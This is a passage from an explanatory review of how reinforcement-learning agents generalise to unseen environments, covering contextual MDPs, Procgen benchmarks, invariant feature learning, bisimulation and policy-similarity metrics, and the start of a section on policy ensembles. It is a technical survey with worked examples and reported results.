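# Invariant features, policy ensembles and adaptive policies as routes to generalisation in reinforcement learning

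## The problem of acting in environments not seen in training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a neural network controlling a game character or a robot, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. Agents trained this way have mastered Atari games and StarCraft II and have steered balloons through the stratosphere. They are also brittle. An agent that has mastered ten levels of a video game often fails badly on the eleventh, as Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues observed in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

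Researchers have tried three main approaches to this problem. They can train the agent to ignore differences between environments that don't matter to the task, train several agents on different subsets of the environments and combine their decisions, or have the agent work out which environment it is in and adapt its behaviour.

### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a distribution p(s₀) over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its return is the sum of the rewards,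 often with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return. Often the agent sees only part of the state, such as a screen image that shows where objects are but not how fast they move. The model is then a partially observable MDP, and it matters what information the policy uses. A memoryless policy chooses actions using only the current observation, while a history-dependent policy also uses the earlier observations, actions and rewards of the episode.

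This model does not require a second environment, and for years researchers tested agents on the same game they had trained them on. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) showed that this practice can hide a failure to generalise. The researchers trained agents on a fixed sequence of game levels, where finishing one level led to the next. In most games the agents became competent over the first several levels. When the researchers then shuffled the levels, the agents' scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

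### Contexts, and the gap between training and test

In a simple platform game, the player starts on the left and has to run and jump to a coin on the right. The background colour, platform layout and strength of gravity vary from one episode to the next. The context is everything that varies between episodes but stays fixed within each one.

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, gave the idea its formal shape. A contextual MDP is a tuple (C, S, A, M), where C is the set of contexts and M assigns to each context c an ordinary MDP:

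M(c) = (S, A, Tᶜ, Rᶜ, pᶜ)

These MDPs share the same states and actions, but their transitions, rewards and starting states may depend on the context c. The motivating case was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location or device, which the site may be unable to observe.

This can also be written as an ordinary MDP with c added to the state. Hallak and colleagues thought that a poor description, because the context never changes during an episode and the enlarged state space therefore splits into parts with no path between them. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does write the state as a pair (s, c), and gives probability zero to any transition that changes c. The two versions are equivalent, but the pair makes it easier to see that if the agent cannot observe c, its problem is partially observable,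 even if it observes everything else.

To study generalisation, a researcher picks a set of training contexts C_train and a set of test contexts C_test. Write J(π, C) for the return of policy π averaged over the contexts in C. Zero-shot generalisation is the performance J(π, C_test) with no further training in the test contexts. The generalisation gap is

Gap(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test).

Kirk and colleagues define zero-shot generalisation for history-dependent policies, so despite the name, the agent may adjust to a new context within a test episode. It may not practise over several test episodes. Adaptive policies therefore rely entirely on adjusting within the episode.

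The generalisation gap can mislead when used alone, because a policy that acts at random will score about equally badly in training and test environments and so have a gap near zero. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap alongside the test return.

Generalisation also depends heavily on how far the test contexts lie from the training ones. In an example from the survey, training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and varies gravity over the same range with friction fixed at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in an unfamiliar way. A test with friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 lies outside the training range, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard policy to do the right thing there. Newer work tends to separate these cases. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026)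 defines one test set within the training distribution and another beyond it.

### Which differences should change what the player does

Kirk and colleagues sort variation into four kinds by which part of the MDP the context changes: the observations, the states (including where an episode starts), the dynamics or the reward. The platform game has the first three, and the player must handle each differently.

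The background colour of a game level should not affect a policy's actions. If a jump is right against a blue sky, it is also right against a red one, and a policy that acts differently has learned a correlation that happened to hold in its training levels.

A player should act differently when a level's layout changes, since jumping where the last level had a gap will miss the gap in this one. But because the layout is visible on the screen, a single memoryless policy can act correctly in every level, provided it responds to the platforms and has not memorised a sequence of moves. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) uses a small world of four rooms as a clear example. The context consists entirely of the agent's position and heading, the goal and the doorways, all of which are visible at the first step.

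Changes in gravity are harder to handle than changes in texture. Gravity affects how long a jump lasts and so when to take off, yet a single frame looks the same under strong and weak gravity. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, describe the equivalent problem for simulated robots that observe only the positions and velocities of their joints. Gravity affects acceleration, which cannot be inferred from velocity at a single moment, so no memoryless policy can choose the best action under both low and high gravity. Their principle is that a fair benchmark should admit one policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. Hidden gravity violates this principle, while random textures do not. The problem can be fixed by giving the policy either the gravity value as an extra input or the recent history from which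 to infer it.

A policy that cannot tell contexts apart can still maximise its average return. Irpan and Song grant that this may be enough for someone who wants robustness, but the result need not be the best policy in any one environment. The compromise is worse when the contexts conflict more sharply. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence*, gives an extreme example with two actions and two contexts, each numbered 0 or 1, and a reward of 1 when the action and the context differ and 0 otherwise. If both contexts are equally likely, every policy that cannot tell them apart earns ½ per step on average, and more training will not help. A history-dependent policy can guess once, infer the context from the reward, and choose correctly from then on. Its expected return over an episode of H steps is H − ½, compared with H/2 for a memoryless policy. In practice, a single step is rarely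 enough to identify the context.

The last kind of difference between environments is in reward. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) describes an empty grid in which the goal is sometimes to the agent's left and sometimes to its right. The moves work the same way in both cases, but a move towards the goal in one case leads away from it in the other. If the coin in the platform game could be at either end, the player would need to see it or receive some other sign of where it was.

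Benchmarks cover these kinds unevenly. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. This is largely because it is easier to repaint a simulator or rearrange its objects than to build one with adjustable physics. As a result, much of the evidence on generalisation comes from cases where the agent can already see what it needs.

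### Three forms of policy

The simplest response to variation is to train on more of it. Domain randomisation trains one policy across many randomly varied versions of a simulator. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) describe the hope that, with enough variety in simulation, the real world may look like one more variation. They randomised the rendering of simulated scenes, using unrealistic textures, and obtained a detector that located real objects to within 1.5 cm, accurately enough to guide a robot's grasp. Their randomisation changed how scenes looked, but when variation calls for different actions, a context-unaware policy (a memoryless policy given neither the context nor an estimate of it) learns what works on average. Biedenkapp notes that this is often suboptimal in individual environments.

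Domain randomisation determines which contexts the agent encounters in training, but not how the policy should handle them. Invariant features, policy ensembles and adaptive policies are three different ways of handling them.

A policy built on invariant features has the form π(a | φ(s)), where φ is a filter, usually the first layers of the network, that turns the observation s into features. Ideally, φ(s) is the same for two frames that differ only in background colour, so the policy cannot react to the colour, even if that shade never appeared in training. The filter must still keep the layout, which the policy needs to choose its actions. It cannot help with changes in gravity, because the frame does not contain that information.

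A policy ensemble consists of policies π₁, …, π_M, each trained on a different subset of levels, and a rule for combining them. The plainest rule is the average:

π(a | s) = (1/M) · [π₁(a | s) + … + π_M(a | s)]

If one member of an ensemble has learned to jump at a red sky because of a coincidence in its own training levels, the others probably have not, and they outvote it. Disagreement among the members can also indicate uncertainty about an unseen level. But if every member is memoryless and the rule for combining them is fixed, the ensemble is memoryless too, so it cannot infer a level's gravity from earlier observations.

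An adaptive policy has the form π(a | s, ĉ), where ĉ is an estimate of the context. A context encoder, a network that reads recent observations and actions, produces the estimate. After one or two jumps, these inputs contain evidence about gravity, so the policy can choose different actions for identical frames when gravity differs. The benefit depends on ĉ becoming accurate early enough in the episode to affect the result.

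### CoinRun and Procgen

Many of the measurements in this field come from two related benchmarks. CoinRun, which Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a platform game much like the running example with gravity held constant. The player has to get past obstacles that kill on contact to reach a coin at the far right, and only the coin brings reward. A number called the seed fully determines each level, so researchers can generate as many levels as they like and hold some back. In the main experiment, agents trained for 256 million steps on level sets of different sizes. With the stronger of the two network designs, the average success rates over five runs were as follows.

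| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Success on the training levels barely changes, while success on new levels rises by more than thirty points. An agent trained on a hundred levels performs almost perfectly on those levels but worse on new ones.

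Procgen, from the 2019 paper by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, extends the method to 16 games, including CoinRun, all with 15 actions and small colour images as observations. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. Because experiments of that size need so much computation, the paper recommends training on 500 levels for 200 million steps in the hard mode, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy mode, and testing on the full range of levels. The 200-level version became the usual protocol and is still used, for example in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), which trains on the first 200 levels of each game and tests on later ones.

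Two features of Procgen limit what we can conclude from its scores. First, a single seed determines everything about a level without describing any of it, so a researcher cannot vary the layout while keeping the colours fixed. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) therefore rebuilt the games in *C-Procgen* to expose more than 200 separate parameters, including movement speed and jumping ability. Second, the games require little memory. In their default form, memoryless policies do about as well as recurrent ones, and Kirk and colleagues list Procgen as varying only observations and states. Procgen is a reasonable test of invariant features and ensembles, but it gives an adaptive policy little to infer, so a good score is weak evidence about how a policy would handle problems like hidden gravity.

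The gap between scores on training and unseen levels in Procgen is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the score of random play and the rule for choosing actions. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents for 8 million steps on 200 levels of eight Procgen games and compared them with a player that acts at random. In Heist, a maze game with locks and keys, the agents scored 2.88 on unseen levels and the random player 3.15, a difference within the noise. Training for 25 million steps raised the agents' score on the training levels to 6.94, where random play earns 3.54, but did not change their score on unseen levels. In Miner, agents scored 5.93 on unseen levels when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, but only 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which is below the random player's 1.17.

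### Where the survey places the three routes

Kirk and colleagues sort methods by how they address the difference between training and test. One group, which includes domain randomisation, makes the training contexts more like the test contexts. Another handles the remaining differences through built-in assumptions, regularisation (penalties and noise that favour simpler solutions), learned invariances or online adaptation. A third group addresses difficulties specific to reinforcement learning, such as training data that shift as the policy improves.

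The survey has no separate category for ensembles. It puts IAPE and LEEP, which train policies on subsets of the training levels, under learned invariances, because whatever remains after merging many policies should not depend on the peculiarities of any one level. It puts methods that infer the context under online adaptation. These include UP-OSI and RMA, which give the policy an estimate of the context, and VariBAD, whose recurrent network builds up a summary of the current environment during the episode.

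These categories overlap. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that data augmentation, which alters training images by recolouring or masking them, can be seen either as adding training data or as enforcing an invariance. Ensembles can also be adaptive. TW-MCL, which the survey classifies under online adaptation, trains an ensemble of models of the environment's dynamics and, once deployed, plans with whichever has been predicting most accurately.

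## Learning features that ignore what varies

A filter φ(s) that drops the background colour and keeps the layout is hard to learn because nothing in the pixels marks the colour as irrelevant, so training needs a criterion for what to discard. Researchers proposed several in 2020 and 2021: keep only the variables that cause reward, remove whatever reveals which environment an observation came from, give two screens the same features if the same rewards follow from both, or give them the same features if the same actions are right in both. All of these would discard the background colour, but they lead to different features when the layout changes, and the choice of criterion then determines whether the filter helps.

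### Keeping only the causes of reward

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) studies environments that differ only in appearance. In a block MDP, a hidden state s generates the observation x that the agent receives. The environments share their hidden states, dynamics and rewards, but each has its own rule for turning a state into an observation. Every observation must come from exactly one state, so a function that maps x back to s exists in principle. For example, new kitchen wallpaper changes what a dish-washing robot sees but nothing relevant to its task. Environments that differ in a hidden gravity setting fall outside this family because gravity changes the dynamics.

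Invariant causal prediction, a statistical method from 2016, offers a way to choose which features to keep. The relation between a cause and its effect holds when other parts of the world change, but a coincidental correlation often does not. The method therefore compares several environments and keeps the variables whose relation to a target stays the same in all of them.

The direct causes of reward are not enough for an agent that has to predict its return. In CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but later rewards also depend on how fast both are moving. The algorithm therefore works backwards:

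1. Find the variables that cause the reward.
2. For each variable found, find the variables that cause its next value.
3. Stop when no new variables appear.

The result is the set of the reward's causal ancestors. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues prove that a filter keeping these variables preserves rewards and transitions in every environment of the family, including unseen ones. Beyond the block structure, the proof assumes that the components of the next observation are independent given the current one, and that each environment corresponds to an intervention on a single observed variable. Recovering the set from data also requires training environments that vary enough to expose the coincidences, and a single environment may not be sufficient.

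A small test had three observed variables. The first two followed separate random walks, and the third was a noisy copy of the second, delayed by one step. After training on three environments, the algorithm kept only the first two variables. A linear predictor that used those two made no extra error when the researchers set the third to new values. An ordinary least-squares predictor gave the third variable some weight, so its error could grow without limit.

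This search takes time exponential in the number of variables, handles only linear relations, and needs the variables as input, so it cannot start from an image. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) replaces the search with a constraint on learned features:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w · φ(xᵉ)) over φ and w, such that w is the best predictor on top of φ in every training environment e.

Here Rᵉ is the prediction error in environment e. Suppose red skies accompany wide gaps in one set of levels and narrow gaps in another. If φ contains the sky's colour, the best w differs between the two sets, which violates the constraint, so φ must exclude the colour. In practice, training replaces the strict constraint with a penalty.

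Invariant Policy Optimization (IPO) applies this idea to policies. It aims for a single rule for choosing actions from the features that is optimal in all training environments. In *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) tested IPO on a linear control problem with extra inputs that correlated with the best action during training. IPO solved both training environments optimally but did very badly when the extra inputs changed, which suggests that it still relied on them.

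### Training against a classifier

To learn from images, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues add a second network that works against the encoder. Their system, MISA, has an encoder φ for the shared state and another encoder for whatever is specific to each environment. Further networks predict the next features and the reward, and a decoder rebuilds the next image from both sets of features. A classifier C takes φ(x) and predicts which training environment x came from. Training alternates between two updates:

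1. Improve C at identifying the environment.
2. Adjust φ and the prediction networks to minimise J = J_D + α_R · J_R − α_C · H(C(φ(x))).

J_D is the error in predicting the next image, J_R is the error in predicting the reward, and α_R and α_C are weights. H is the entropy of the classifier's output, which is highest when C gives every environment equal probability and so does no better than random guessing. An encoder that discarded everything would also maximise H, but the prediction errors would rise.

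In one experiment, the researchers trained MISA on two versions of a simulated running robot with different background colours, then measured its prediction error on new colours. MISA had a lower error than both a model trained on the pooled data and IRM, which was "very brittle to tune". MISA did worse when trained on only one background, because nothing in the training data then shows that the background can change.

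Another experiment encouraged agents to rely on the misleading signal by making it less noisy than the true one. Each observation contained a slightly noisy version of the true state and a less noisy copy, which was multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 at test. MISA's generalisation gap was much smaller than that of a standard agent trained on both environments together.

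Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use adversarial training to discourage features that carry information about the particular episode. Many agents use one network both to choose actions and to estimate the value of a state, the return still to come. Suppose two levels of the platform game begin with the same layout on screen, but one is twice as long. The right first move is the same in both, but the values differ because the coin in the longer level is further away and its reward is discounted more. To predict both values, a shared network has to tell the levels apart by incidental details such as the background, and the policy can then come to depend on those details.

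Their first algorithm, DAAC, therefore uses separate networks. The policy network would learn poorly without the denser training signal that value prediction provides, so it also predicts the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. *Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping for Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the objective for the policy network as

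J_DAAC = J_π + H_π − L_A,

where J_π is the usual policy objective, H_π is a bonus for varied actions and L_A is the squared error of the predicted advantage.

The second algorithm, IDAAC, adds a discriminator D, which receives the features of two observations from the same episode and estimates the probability that the first came earlier. The encoder minimises −½ log D − ½ log(1 − D), which is lowest at D = ½, when the features no longer reveal the order. Domain adversarial reinforcement learning (DARL), also from 2021, trains the encoder adversarially against a classifier of visual domains, such as different backgrounds.

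Adversarial methods need a label for the information they remove. MISA uses the environment's number, DARL the visual domain and IDAAC the order of frames. These methods also penalise every feature that predicts the label, including useful ones. If the training levels with red skies also have the widest gaps, gap width helps to identify the environment, so the adversarial term pushes the encoder to discard it even though the player needs it. The harm is greatest in tasks where the right action depends on the context.

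### Comparing screens by the rewards that follow

Bisimulation requires no environment labels. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. This is too strict for most learning problems, since a tiny difference in reward makes two states count as entirely different. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance. For a fixed policy it is

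d(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ · W(P(s), P(t)),

where r(s) is the expected reward in state s and P(s) is the distribution over next states. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of turning one distribution into the other when moving probability from s′ to t′ costs d(s′, t′) per unit. The distance d appears on both sides of the equation, so one way to compute it is to set all distances to zero and apply the formula repeatedly until they stop changing.

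Suppose γ = 0.9 and a screen with a blue background brings no reward, but the next screen brings a coin worth 1, and then the level ends. A second screen has a red background and is otherwise the same. The immediate rewards match, as do the rewards one step later, so the distance between the two screens is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, although almost every pixel differs.

A third screen is blue, like the first, but has no coin. The screen after it gives a reward of 0, while the screen after the first gives 1, so the distance between those next screens is 1. The distance between the first and third screens is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, although the images are nearly identical. If the third screen had a coin that the player reached only half the time, half of the probability would have to move a distance of 1, and the third screen's distance from the first would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

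Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the metric into a training objective for images. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), trains an encoder φ so that the distance between two sets of features matches the bisimulation distance between the observations. Each round of training has five steps:

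1. Draw a batch of stored experience and shuffle a copy of it to form pairs of observations i and j.
2. Encode both observations as zᵢ = φ(sᵢ) and zⱼ = φ(sⱼ).
3. Use a learned model to predict the next features of each as Gaussian distributions P̂ᵢ and P̂ⱼ.
4. Adjust φ to reduce (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ · W₂(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ))².
5. Update the policy and the predictive model.

Under the Gaussian assumption, the squared Wasserstein distance is ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Σᵢ^½ − Σⱼ^½‖² for means μ and covariance matrices Σ, so the algorithm does not have to solve a transport problem for each pair. DBC also has no decoder to reconstruct the image, so no term in its loss rewards storing details such as clouds or wallpaper.

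If the encoder groups states that lie within ε of each other, the best achievable return provably changes by at most 2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)), where c is the weight on future differences. This bound is loose. It is 200ε when γ and c are both 0.9, and errors in learning the metric add to it.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control suite, a standard set of movement tasks. With plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs images generally did best. With natural videos playing in the background, DBC did substantially better than the alternatives. An agent trained using DBC with moving coloured circles in the background could also act in front of natural videos without further training.

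In a highway driving simulator, DBC covered an average of 179 metres per episode. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learned directly from the images, covered 123. DeepMDP, which learns features by predicting the reward and the next features, covered 107, but its crashes were less severe than DBC's. These results came from only three training runs.

DBC uses the reward to identify what matters. Its features for walking should also serve for running, because both depend on forward speed, but they may omit objects that the robot would later have to pick up. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) tests bisimulation features in a maze with added noise and similarly concludes that they suit a known reward but are less suitable for general pretraining when the task may change. It also notes that DBC's predictive model can make the features retain noise that is correlated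 over time, because such noise helps to predict the next observation.

### Comparing screens by the right actions

When layouts differ, rewards can be a poor guide to which states call for the same action. Suppose two levels of a platform game are equally long, and the player collects the coin on the tenth move in both. The player has to jump on the fourth move in level A and on the sixth in level B. Every other move, including those after the coin, is a step to the right. The correct action depends on the distance to the obstacle, but the time to the reward depends on the distance to the coin.

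Agarwal and colleagues therefore replace the difference in rewards with a difference in optimal actions. Their policy similarity metric is

d*(x, y) = DIST(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ · W(P*(x), P*(y)),

where π* is the optimal policy in each level and P* is the distribution over next states when the player follows it. For a choice between discrete actions, DIST is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two policies choose the same action and 1 if they always choose different ones. With γ = 0.9, the two metrics treat the example levels in opposite ways.

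| Screens compared | Distance by rewards | Distance by optimal actions |
|---|---|---|
| Start of A and start of B | 0 | 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.32 |
| Just before the jump in A and just before the jump in B | 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ ≈ 1.19 | 0 |

The reward-based metric merges the two starting screens because the coin is ten moves away in both, even though the player must jump at different times. It also separates the two screens where the player should jump, because the coin is seven moves away in one and five in the other. The action-based metric aligns the screens by the player's distance from the obstacle, which the player can use in a new level.

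Suppose the player copies the optimal action from the nearest match x in a familiar environment whenever it reaches a state y in a new one. Its expected discounted disagreement with the optimal policy is then at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the distance d*(x, y). If the distance is zero, the copied policy is optimal. With γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 19, so the guarantee is useful only for very close matches. Finding the nearest match exactly would also require the optimal policy for the new environment, so the encoder has to use training levels to learn a notion of similarity that carries over to new ones.

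The training procedure, which produces policy similarity embeddings (PSEs), works as follows:

1. Obtain good policies for the training levels and use them to compute the distances between screens.
2. For each screen in one level, find its nearest match in another.
3. Train the encoder to give the matched screens similar features and other pairs dissimilar ones, weighting each pair by its similarity exp(−d*/β), where β sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

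The main test was a jumping game with 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights, giving 286 tasks. Agents trained on 18 of them and were tested on the other 268. The table gives the average percentage of unseen tasks solved over 100 runs. All three methods used RandConv, a form of data augmentation that applies random filters to the training images. The wide arrangement spread out the training tasks so that most test tasks fell between them. The narrow arrangement required agents to extrapolate, and the random one drew the training tasks at random.

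| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandConv alone | 50.7% | 33.7% | 71.3% |
| With reward-based bisimulation | 41.4% | 17.4% | 33.4% |
| With PSEs | 87.0% | 52.4% | 83.4% |

Adding reward-based bisimulation made the agent worse in all three arrangements, as expected from the example of the two levels. PSEs helped in all three, but in the narrow arrangement the agent succeeded only near its training tasks. Without augmentation, an agent using PSEs solved 9.3% of the narrow tasks, slightly fewer than one using ordinary regularisation.

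How the encoder learns the distances matters as much as the metric. When Agarwal and colleagues kept the action-based metric but fitted feature distances to it directly, as DBC does, success in the wide arrangement fell from 87.0% to 17.5%. The encoder often placed screens with the same optimal behaviour far apart.

Colour sometimes matters. In a variant of the game, the agent had to jump over red obstacles but strike green ones. RandConv hurt performance here because randomising colours made the two kinds of obstacle hard to tell apart. PSEs kept the distinction because the optimal actions for the two kinds differed.

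The method needs good policies for its training levels to compute the distances, but they do not have to be perfect. In the wide arrangement, it generalised nearly as well when these policies chose the wrong action up to 40% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also used learned policies instead of optimal ones on simulated robots with video backgrounds, training on two videos and testing on thirty others. Adding PSEs to DrQ, a strong augmentation method, raised the score for a walking robot from 549 to 789 and for a cartpole from 582 to 749. Some of that gain came from the extra training behind the learned policies. When DrQ also started from those policies, the walking robot scored 709 without PSEs and 829 with them.

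### Where the gains came from

Most papers on behavioural metrics, such as bisimulation, add several components at once and report only the final return. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) separated these components across 370 combinations of task and noise. They compared five metric-learning methods (DBC, a normalised DBC, MICo, RAP and SimSR) with two methods that use no metric, SAC and DeepMDP. They did not test the policy similarity metric.

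All the tasks came from the DeepMind Control suite. In 20 of them, the agent received random numbers along with measurements such as joint positions. The researchers varied how many random numbers there were and how widely they ranged, and in a harder version they mixed these numbers with the real measurements using a random matrix. In the other 14 tasks, the agent received images, with backgrounds that were plain, filled with pixel noise, or taken from photographs or videos in grey or colour.

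The study measured directly how well an encoder removes noise. For a given observation, Pos is the average feature distance to observations with the same relevant state but different noise, and Neg is the average distance to randomly chosen observations. The denoising factor is

DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

An encoder that ignores the noise completely has Pos = 0 and scores 1. If random pairs are three times as far apart as pairs that differ only in noise, the score is 0.5.

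SimSR did best in most tasks with numerical inputs, and RAP did best in most tasks with images. DBC consistently did worst. SAC and DeepMDP, which earlier work had often overlooked, were strong competitors. RAP's success is weak evidence for metric learning, because its published settings include a coefficient of one millionth that, according to Luo and colleagues, almost disables the metric learning in the method.

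Two other components, self-prediction and normalisation, explained much of SimSR's advantage. Self-prediction trains the encoder so that its current features and the action predict its next features, and SimSR's performance dropped sharply without it. Normalisation keeps the features within a consistent numerical range. DeepMDP roughly matched SimSR when the researchers added layer normalisation, a common form, to its encoder's output. The table gives average scores out of 1,000 on three noisy tasks, before and after that change.

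| Method | Finger, hard turn | Walker, run | Quadruped, run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMDP (no metric) | 168 → 926 | 348 → 776 | 381 → 891 |
| SAC (no metric) | 178 → 496 | 635 → 535 | 234 → 484 |
| SimSR | 885 → 917 | 761 → 762 | 847 → 833 |
| DBC | 98 → 96 | 24 → 343 | 220 → 291 |

The researchers then trained separate encoders that had no influence on the agent's behaviour, so that every method learned from data collected by the same kind of agent. Encoders trained only on a metric removed some noise, but less than encoders trained only on self-prediction. Adding a metric to self-prediction generally did not improve the results further.

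The theory is part of the explanation. The original bisimulation metric takes the largest difference over all actions, and Luo and colleagues prove that it gives distance zero to any two observations that differ only in irrelevant noise. That maximum is hard to compute, so all five methods compare observations under the current policy instead, and the guarantee no longer holds in general. Suppose two routes through a level are equally good overall, but one gives its reward sooner. An optimal policy could take the first route when the sky is blue and the second when it is red. The immediate rewards would then differ, so the metric would separate two screens that differ only in colour. The practical methods add further errors by estimating rewards from old experience and next states from an imperfect model.

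The choice of benchmark may also have made the earlier methods look better than they were. The usual test used grey video backgrounds, which turned out to be little harder than plain ones, and even SAC lost little when the videos changed between training and test. Colour videos caused a larger drop, and every method struggled with unseen photographs. A photograph stays fixed throughout training, so the agent gets little evidence that the background can vary. MISA had a similar problem when it trained on a single background.

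These results come from simulated robots, mostly walking and running, with SAC as the base algorithm and noise that never affects the right action. Based on these results, self-prediction with normalised features is a better starting point than a bisimulation loss in this setting. The experiments did not test differing layouts, where the policy similarity metric had its clearest success.

### Revisions of the metric

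Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, change how the metric compares rewards. The usual formula first averages the reward in each state and then takes the difference. Suppose the policy has two equally likely actions in each of two states, one worth 0 and the other worth 1, but the action worth 1 is not the same in both states. Both averages are ½, so the reward difference is 0, although the policies differ. The revised formula takes the difference for every pair of actions and then averages:

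E|r(s, a) − r(t, b)|, with a drawn from the policy in s and b from the policy in t.

In the example, this gives ½. During training, the revision also learns the relative weight of immediate and future differences, whereas earlier methods fix that weight in advance.

The researchers applied both changes to MICo and SimSR and tested them on nine image-based robot tasks, with three training runs each. All the metric methods ran on top of DrQ-v2, a newer version of DrQ. The scores below are averages over the nine tasks.

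| Method | Original metric | Revised metric |
|---|---|---|
| MICo | 298 | 527 |
| SimSR | 311 | 513 |

DrQ-v2 alone averaged 401, so adding the original metrics lowered its score and adding the revised ones raised it. TACO, a more complex method that does not use bisimulation, averaged 560.

These experiments used the default versions of the tasks, without distracting backgrounds, so the gains in learning speed and final performance in familiar environments are not evidence of better generalisation. There is even reason to expect the revised formula to generalise less well. If it compares a state with an exact copy of itself, and the policy there is equally likely to choose an action with reward 0 or one with reward 1, the reward difference is again ½. Two screens that differ only in background would therefore no longer be at distance zero. MICo's original distance has a similar property,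 which Luo and colleagues link to its low denoising factor.

Researchers have also applied bisimulation to agents that plan. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation encoder to a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. Training suppresses irrelevant visual detail in the features the agent uses to plan.

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, address a different weakness. The standard metric compares states within one MDP, whereas each context is an MDP of its own. Their version compares a state s in one MDP with a state t in another:

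d(s, t) = max over actions a of { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(t, a)| + γ · W(P₁(s, a), P₂(t, a)) }.

This distance bounds the difference between the best achievable returns from the two states. It also gives a bound on how much return a policy can lose when it moves from one MDP to the other, and the resulting bounds are strictly tighter than those from the standard metric.

For contexts that share the same states, the distance between a state and its counterpart has a simple upper limit that depends on how much the rewards and transition probabilities differ. If the reward functions are identical, rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.9, then changing 1% of the transition probability gives a limit of 0.9, where the largest possible distance is 10. A change in gravity can shift every landing point slightly, so that the two sets of next states do not overlap at all. The formula then gives a limit of 90,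 which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 10.

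## Training policies on subsets of levels and averaging them

An agent can still recognise its training levels when its encoder discards the background colour. For example, only one level might have two enemies before the first platform, and the encoder can't discard enemies and platforms because the agent needs to see them to get past them. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) tried to keep agents from exploiting such recognition by splitting the training levels among several policies and using only the average of those policies to act.

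### Levels as fixed trees of outcomes

Suppose an enemy in a platform game turns left or right at random. If a training level replays the same random choices every time, its enemy always turns left at the same point, as long as the player makes the same moves. Bertran and colleagues call a level of this kind an instance. Formally, instance i is a deterministic function τⁱ from sequences of actions to trajectories:

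τⁱ(a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = the states, observations and rewards up to step t.

The generator starts an instance by drawing a random initial state and a random appearance, such as a background theme, which lasts for the whole episode. For every possible sequence of actions, it then draws the next state, observation and reward once from the game's usual probabilities and keeps the result. The instance is therefore a tree whose branches are actions. With seven actions and 50 steps, the tree has up to 7⁵⁰ paths, and an agent tries only a tiny fraction of them.

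Training again and again on the same instances changes the problem that the agent faces. In the game itself, the current state and action contain everything relevant to the next state, which is the Markov property. Within a single instance, the actions so far determine what comes next. With a finite set I of instances, the only uncertainty left is which instance the agent is in:

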